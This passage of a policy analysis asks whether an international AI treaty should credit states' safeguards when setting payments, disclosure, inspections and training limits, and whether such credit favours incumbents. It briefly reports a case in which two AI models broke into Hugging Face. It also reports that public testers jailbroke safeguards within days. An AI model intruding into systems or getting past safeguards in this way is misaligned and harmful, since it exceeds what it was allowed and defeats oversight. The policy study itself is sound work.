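The EU avoids double counting by ignoring safeguards when it classifies a model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model has systemic-risk status if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

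Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and they can contest the status at the same time. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a challenge can succeed if the developer shows that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, using evidence such as benchmark results, architecture and training data. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

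Existing or planned safeguards are "not suitable grounds" for an exemption. In the Commission's view, a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks that the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The developer can count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce those risks, but the model's status depends on something close to gross risk.

The Commission can revisit its decisions. A developer that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially. If the Commission itself has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

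The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act allows an exemption based on a model's "specific characteristics", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says a developer may argue that a model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". A company might claim that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is a characteristic of the model rather than a safeguard added to it. The Commission could reply that the model still matches the most advanced models in general ability.

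This precedent supports using gross risk for some but not all treaty duties. Systemic-risk status obliges a developer to evaluate its model, secure it and report serious incidents, but it does not determine how much a country pays or how much compute its companies may use.

### When safeguards fail

Suppose State A's safeguards have a 0.8 chance of working, in which case they remove 90 per cent of its 100 units of gross risk. There is a 0.2 chance that they fail and remove nothing. An inspector who sees them working would record 10 units, but the expected remaining risk is

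(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 100) = 8 + 20 = 28

The failure case accounts for 20 of the 28 units, or about 71 per cent. If the safeguards removed 99 per cent of the risk when they worked, the expected figure would fall only to 20.8. Halving the chance of failure would lower it slightly more, to 19.

Tests can miss failures. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

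The expected figure also does not show whether safeguards would fail together. If A had ten developers with 10 units each and their safeguards failed independently, the chance of all ten failing at once would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on the same technique, a hidden flaw could make them all fail at once, and the chance of that would be one in five. Expected risk is 28 units in both cases, but a treaty meant to prevent the largest disasters should treat the second as much worse.

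A treaty body could allow for failure by using a cautious lower estimate of m. The strictest estimate would assume the worst plausible case, here an m of 0. A milder one would keep the 90 per cent but use the highest plausible chance of failure consistent with the evidence. If that were 0.4, m would be 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The table shows what each estimate would cost A at the earlier price of $2 million a year per unit.

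| Estimate | m | Recorded risk | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 0.90 | 10 | $20 million |
| Expected value | 0.72 | 28 | $56 million |
| Cautious, with a 0.4 chance of failure | 0.54 | 46 | $92 million |
| Worst case | 0 | 100 | $200 million |

Caution is expensive for states whose safeguards work. If A's safeguards are sound, its true risk is 10 units, yet it would pay $72 million a year too much under the milder version and $180 million too much under the strictest. The strictest version would also remove A's financial reason to adopt safeguards. Under the milder one, A could lower its bill by producing better evidence. If new tests cut the highest plausible chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.1, m would rise to 0.81 and the bill would fall to $38 million. The milder version is therefore the better choice for payments. It is also less severe than an output floor of 72.5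 per cent.

### Disclosure, incident reports and inspections

Disclosure duties should depend on gross risk (before safeguards), because a treaty body cannot estimate net risk (after safeguards) without the disclosed information. If a country could disclose less because its net risk was low, the treaty body would lose the evidence that it was low. The best arguments for using net risk are that disclosure can expose trade secrets and that other states have less reason to demand information from a country with a competent regulator. Confidentiality rules can protect the secrets.

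Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between customers, capability research and other uses, and that independent auditors check the figures. They argue that almost any safeguard needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise hide part of its compute and ignore the safeguard there. Suppose a developer with 100 units reports only 80 and applies safeguards with an m of 0.5 only to those. The treaty body would record 40 units of risk when the true figure was 60.

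An incident at a careful developer is especially informative, because it suggests that safeguards may be failing where inspectors thought they worked. Suppose State A has a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year if its safeguards work and a 50 per cent chance if they don't. After one incident, the probability that they are failing rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and expected risk rises from 28 units to 74. A year without an incident lowers expected risk only to about 20. Basing incident reporting on net risk would save careful states time documenting minor failures, but if A's good score excused it from reporting, the treaty body could not update its risk estimate in either case.

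Reporting duties should depend on how serious an incident is, not on the state's safety score, because serious incidents can happen even when scores are good. In July 2026 OpenAI, which comes second in both company rankings, confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

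Basing inspections on net risk is easier to justify, because the treaty body can quickly restore visits, as under nuclear safeguards. But inspections also supply evidence for the safety score, so some should continue whatever the score. Suppose A's gross risk calls for 12 visits a year at random times. If the treaty fixes six visits and multiplies the other six by (1 − m), with m at 0.5, A receives nine. The chance of at least one visit during a two-month violation then drops from 86 to 78 per cent. Scaling all 12 visits would lower it to 63 per cent.

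The reduction should depend on what national inspectors do, since a government may have legal powers before it can use them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. National authorities were further behind. 高 reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025.

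### Limits on training

A wrong score could do the most lasting damage when it sets a limit on training. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but divided that limit by (1 − m) for each state, a state with an m of 0.9 could train with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the state's true m were 0.8, the correct limit would be half that. By the time inspectors found the error, developers could have finished the model, and someone could have stolen it or released its weights.

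Even so, a limit that never responded to better safeguards would eventually block models that developers could build safely. OpenAI made a version of this argument on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company wants AI developers to agree on limits that loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. But OpenAI also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, a danger that a high safety score would not remove.

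Recent treaty drafts set the same training limits for every state, however good its domestic safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new runs on the scale of some existing models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the superintelligence ban described earlier, uses the same two thresholds and adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Better algorithms would gradually allow more capable models to be trained within such limits, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

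Scher and colleagues give two reasons that count against a national discount. They prefer a conservative limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right about alignment, m for loss of control is close to zero in every country, and good domestic oversight does not justify a higher limit. Someone who thinks alignment is easier would find the second reason less persuasive, but would still face the problem that a training run is hard to undo.

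The drafts do take evidence of safety into account, but they apply it to particular projects or to all states at once. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a 15-member council approve exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and other conditions were met. Finke recommends an initial five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. Finke considers progress in safety a more accurate guide than a fixed end date, but harder to verify.

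AI Futures Project's Plan A leaves more to national governments. Rodriguez and Cox explain in an Effective Altruism Forum post that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. Governments could then choose different safeguards, but a treaty body would not have to grant larger training allowances based on those choices. Gross risk is the stronger basis for training limits, and any relaxation should apply to every state or to a project that the parties have reviewed.

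### Research funding and compensation

Discounting a state's payments for safety research is a relatively safe way to reward good practice. If the treaty body undercharges a state, it can usually recover the money in the next bill. A discount leaves inspections and training limits in place, and it should encourage only modest growth in compute if the payments are a small part of what compute costs. There is still a case for basing payments on gross risk, because much of the research prepares for the possibility that current safeguards will fail, and the states with the most capable models would then pose the greatest danger.

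Net risk is therefore the stronger basis, using the milder cautious estimate of m. The treaty should also set the total research budget before dividing it. Otherwise, at $2 million per unit, A's contribution would fall from $200 million to $92 million, and the research would lose $108 million. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* leaves safety research to voluntary contributions, which avoids these calculations but also gives up the incentive.

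Compensation for harm that has already happened should depend on the damage, with no discount for a state's safeguards. Victims in other countries did not choose the risk, and their losses are the same however careful the state was. The argument for a discount is that a careful state deserves less blame, as a careful driver does, but a state with effective safeguards will already cause less damage on average and so pay less. Finke notes that existing liability systems can measure the damage, but it may be unclear whether the AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer was responsible.

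A disaster could also cost more than one state can pay, so the treaty might need a compensation fund that states pay into beforehand. Like insurance premiums, these payments should reflect expected damage, so they should be based on net risk, provided the estimate includes the case where safeguards fail. If the fund charged A for 10 units of risk when A's expected risk was 28, it would collect only about 36 per cent of what it should expect to pay out for A over time.

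## Whether the adjustment rewards incumbents

A discount on treaty payments would be worth most to the United States and China, because they have the most gross risk to discount. Critics who call this a reward for incumbents might mean that only rich states can afford the oversight that earns a discount, that large companies can bear costs their smaller rivals cannot, or that the states writing the criteria will model them on their own institutions. These complaints need different answers, but each answer depends partly on whether the incumbent gets a lower rate or a lower total bill.

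### Lower rates and lower bills

An incumbent can pay less for each unit of gross risk and still pay far more in total. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its chip restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The table applies that ratio to two imaginary states and keeps the earlier price of $2 million a year for each recorded unit of risk.

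| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | 110 | 10 |
| Safety score | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recorded risk | 55 | 9 |
| Cost per unit of gross risk | $1 million | $1.8 million |
| Total bill | $110 million | $18 million |
| Bill without an adjustment | $220 million | $20 million |

The leader's rate is 44 per cent lower than the follower's, but its total bill is six times as large. To pay less than the follower, the leader would need a score above 0.92, which the evidence on AI safeguards could not support.

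The adjustment still saves the leader $110 million and the follower only $2 million. If the price per unit is fixed, this does not hurt the follower. But if the treaty has to raise $240 million regardless of the scores, the follower's share rises from 8 to 14 per cent and its bill from $20 million to $34 million. The follower then pays for part of the leader's discount, even though its own safeguards have earned it some credit.

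This is a problem for a research budget that the treaty fixes in advance. One solution is to charge small states a fixed price per unit and divide the rest of the cost among the large states, so that careless large states would pay for the discounts given to careful ones.

### What oversight costs a small state

The leader would also find it easier to earn its score. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. If a centre of that size raised a state's score from 0.1 to 0.5, the leader would save $88 million a year, slightly more than the centre cost. The follower would save $8 million, less than a tenth of the cost. A small state could manage with a smaller centre, but it would still need specialists in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, however few models they tested.

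But money does not guarantee good oversight. The Institute for Progress also argues that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up fully with automated AI research. In the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Colombia all score higher than the United States, and Nigeria scores higher than China. The index is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but it shows that the largest AI powers would not automatically come top in a score of oversight.

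Rich and poor states differ more sharply in the legal force of their frameworks. The index counts a case each time a country's frameworks cover one of the index's topics. A treaty body that credited only binding rules would leave out 78 per cent of the Global South's cases, against 42 per cent of the Global North's. About 36 cases would count across the 39 African countries in the index, fewer than one per country. The index also records evidence of implementation in only 45 per cent of the South's cases.

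Ignoring non-binding rules would often be the right way to assess risk, because a strategy document does not make a model safer. But it would leave many poor states with almost no credit at the start, which the treaty would have to address.

### Allowing for unequal capacity

A state's capacity should affect what it pays, not its score. Suppose a rich state and a poor one each have 20 units of gross risk, and safeguards remove 0.4 of it in the rich state and 0.2 in the poor one. If a treaty body gave both a score of 0.4 because the poor state had done as well as its means allowed, it would record 12 units for the poor state instead of the true 16. People in other countries would bear the 4 unrecorded units. The treaty body could instead record all 16 units and cut the poor state's price from $2 million to $1.5 million a unit, which would produce the same $24 million bill as the inflated score.

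An ordinary score already rises when safeguards improve, so a separate bonus for improvement would mostly reward a low starting point. Since the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average number of topics that national frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The South would earn more credit if improvement were measured in percentage terms (88 per cent against 35), but the North would earn more if it were measured by topics added (2.9 against 2.2). Either measure would favour a government that delayed its rules until the counting began over one that acted early.

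Technical help avoids these distortions because it raises the true value of m. States can also share its cost. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that supervising certain AI systems separately in each member state would take at least 117 staff, while a central office could do it with 55. A shared $84 million centre that raised the scores of ten states like the follower by 0.4 would save them $80 million a year in total, so a small subsidy would make it worthwhile.

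There is political demand for such help. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told a UN meeting on AI governance in July that governments should focus on building capacity, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). But training evaluators takes time, and a state that depends on foreign evaluators may have to accept their view of good oversight.

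Finally, the treaty could exempt states with little advanced AI. This would lose little coverage if their combined activity was small, but a sharp cut-off would give a state just below it a reason not to grow, or to hide its growth. A free allowance for every state would work better. If the first five units were free, the follower's bill would halve and the leader's would fall by less than 5 per cent. The allowance should apply to payments but not to disclosure, because developers could otherwise spread their data centres across states that reported nothing. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that uneven adoption of rules creates such regulatory havens.

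### Compliance costs by company size

Governments would pass on to developers much of the work of earning a score, through audits, tests and paperwork. Evidence from other regulation suggests that this kind of burden can be heaviest for mid-sized firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, measures the share of firms' wage bills spent on compliance tasks. The share peaked at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47 per cent greater than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent greater than at the largest. These figures imply that the largest firms' share was about 25 per cent greater than the smallest firms'. If AI followed the same pattern, the burden would be heaviest for mid-sized challengers, which may be the companies best placed to threaten an incumbent.

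Studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, point more clearly to an advantage for large firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reviews research in which technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Other researchers found that firms stored 26 per cent less data but that their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The overall cost was modest, but it fell on small firms, and large ones benefited from the market concentration that followed.

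The figures for AI are weaker, and most are forecasts:

- The European Commission put the cost of documentation and information duties at about €8,000 for a high-risk AI system. It proposed relief worth about €2,000 of this for companies just above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized firms. For several other proposed changes, it had no reliable evidence from which to calculate a saving.
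- Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*, describes a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups. About half expected compliance to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, and 19 per cent expected it to cost more.
- The German AI Association, an industry group, put the cost at €300,000 a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article against the AI Act.

The gap between €8,000 and €300,000 arises partly because the lower figure covers only paperwork, while the higher one includes certification and staff. Officials may also underestimate costs. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls such estimates notoriously unreliable. California expected one risk-assessment rule to take a firm 120 hours in its first year, but two chatbots that AEI asked to play compliance officers estimated 400 to 580 hours. The chatbots' figures are guesses,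 so they add little evidence about the true cost.

If the German figure is right and the cost is the same for every company, it would equal 10 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of €3 million and 0.06 per cent for one with €500 million. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites research in which a 200 per cent rise in compliance costs would cut a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to −7 per cent. That 20-point drop implies that compliance took a tenth of revenue before the rise, so the example may not describe a typical AI start-up.

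Legislators often deal with this problem by exempting smaller companies. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* says that SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to use the same figure when it takes effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay rather than the danger its models pose, and a start-up with few customers could still build a very capable model. A treaty could use capability to decide which developers need testing and revenue to decide how much they pay for it.

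The way a treaty body combines company scores would also affect small companies. Suppose a start-up has 0.1 units of its state's gross risk and raises its m from 0.1 to 0.6. If the national score weights companies by compute, the state saves only $100,000 a year, so its government has little reason to impose a €300,000 burden on the start-up. If the national score is the worst developer's score, a single start-up could cost the state its whole discount, so the government might prefer to close the start-up.

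Cheaper compliance would help more directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests open-source compliance tools, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and sandboxes where start-ups can test products under a regulator's supervision. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Waiting would narrow the advantage of large firms, but it could be dangerous if the rule concerned a catastrophic risk. A treaty body could instead offer small developers free tests from the start.

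### Company influence over the criteria

Incumbents may also try to influence what the score measures. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the officials meant to control it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all these conditions. A large company could push for the score to reward things it already has, such as a big safety department, and describe this as raising standards.

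Many people already suspect the leading companies' motives. In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading developers to slow or pause frontier research together if they could verify one another's compliance. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) links the call to the listing and argues that a pause would raise barriers to new entrants and extend the company's advantage. It also reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thinks Anthropic uses talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source rivals.

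The timing does not prove a commercial motive, because the company could have believed its warning and also expected to profit from it. The commentary comes from the same state-backed centre as the Fudan index, and that centre has its own reasons to doubt an American company. But the commentary's argument about entry barriers does not depend on anyone's motives, because a pause could protect the leading company even if it proposed the pause in good faith.

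A related concern arose in September, when four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, but their lawyer objected to safety rules set by "private self-serving agreements". That objection would apply to criteria that the leading companies agreed among themselves and then handed to negotiators, but largely not to criteria that governments negotiated in public.

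Incumbents do not always want stricter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that even modest compliance requirements could undermine US national security by slowing progress. Incumbents might therefore try to weaken the criteria as well as make them expensive for others to meet.

Criteria based on results are harder to manipulate in either direction. A developer with 30 staff can pass a jailbreak test if its safeguards work, but it cannot match the size of an incumbent's safety department. The treaty body should also set the weights before it sees any company's results and exclude people with a financial interest in a developer from that decision.

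### Whose institutions become the standard

Even without company influence, governments that write the criteria may mistake their own institutions for good practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The American laws and bills it cites, from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities with international approaches. A score that gave points for published frameworks would favor these places. China relies more on security assessments before a service launches, and none of the three Chinese companies in the earlier table had a framework when researchers checked.

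Anthropic's *2028* shows why Chinese officials might distrust such a score. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also urges the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The lack of published results is relevant evidence about safety, though developers may have run tests without publishing them. But an official in Beijing who read it alongside the call for a US lead could reasonably conclude that a safety score would become another way to hold China back.

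Chinese diplomats have made a broader version of this complaint. Xinhua reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that exclusive "small circles" in technology harm the development of smaller countries and split technical standards. Fu said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and called for developing countries to have a stronger voice. In the same speech, he also asked governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cooperation against AI risks.

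Scholars and institutes in the Global South have raised similar concerns, but they do not all see China as an outsider. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) counts companies in the United States, Europe and China as incumbents that can set the terms on which others join debates about AI. Ray, an Indian scholar writing about AI and climate policy, wanted to revive the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and urged developing countries to engage early, before a few powerful actors fixed the rules. China has since led the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which could promote Chinese institutions as a standard in the same way.

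Open models are a more specific source of conflict. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes a declaration that stressed open-source and accessible AI, respect for national sovereignty and voluntary cooperation. A safety score that puts open models in the lowest band for misuse could look like an attack on poorer countries' cheapest route to AI. The treaty could reduce this conflict by attributing the risk to the state whose developer releases the weights, not to the states where people use them. But developers might then release fewer open models, and poorer countries would be among those harmed.

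A better set of criteria would describe what oversight must achieve and leave the choice of institution to each state. For example, inspectors could ask whether someone independent of the developer tests dangerous models before release and can block their release, rather than whether the state has an AI safety institute. A Chinese regulator could meet that criterion through a security assessment if it covered catastrophic risks and inspectors could see how it worked. A well-known institute that needed companies' permission to test their models would not meet it.

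### The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

Critics could compare the adjustment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they (or, for Russia, the Soviet Union) had tested a weapon before 1967. All other parties must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The five promised to pursue disarmament negotiations, but the treaty set no deadline, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. India has never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

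The comparison fails in two ways. The five owe their status to a cutoff date that no other state can now meet, whereas a safety score would depend on current practice, so new states could earn a high score and incumbents could lose theirs. The five are also exempt from the treaty's central prohibition, while the leader in the earlier example has no exemption and pays six times as much as the follower.

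The Fudan commentary also points to a technical difference. Nuclear technology needs expensive facilities that few states have, while thousands of start-ups, laboratories and open-source groups work on AI. This should make it harder for a few states to keep AI to themselves. But the argument is weaker for the most capable models, because training them takes huge amounts of compute and a few countries have most of it.

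The comparison becomes much more accurate if the score decides what a state may build. If high-scoring states could train models that the treaty denied to everyone else, they could use those models to extend their lead and pay for better oversight. Even if any state could formally qualify for a high score, it could become a permanent privilege if only the founding states could ever afford to meet the criteria. To prevent this, the criteria could expire every few years unless a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of those that do not both voted to renew them.

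### The cost of giving no credit

An unadjusted metric is also biased, because it favours whoever spends least on safety. One of the Institute for Progress's tests for AI policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Suppose two states each have 100 units of gross risk. One spends $30 million a year on safeguards that remove half of it, and the other spends nothing. The table shows what each would pay in duties and safeguards combined.

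| Rule | Careful state | Reckless state |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $230 million | $200 million |
| Full adjustment | $130 million | $200 million |
| Adjustment limited to 27.5% | $175 million | $200 million |

Without an adjustment, the careful state pays $30 million more than the reckless one, although it imposes half as much risk on everyone else. A small, careful state with 10 units and a score of 0.5 would pay $20 million in duties instead of $10 million, so refusing credit to restrain incumbents would also penalise some of the states it was meant to protect.

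The case for credit is only as strong as the evidence that the safeguards work, since paperwork alone might earn the same discount. The 27.5 per cent limit, borrowed from the bank rules, would cap the savings from false paperwork, while a state with real safeguards would still pay $25 million less than its reckless neighbour.
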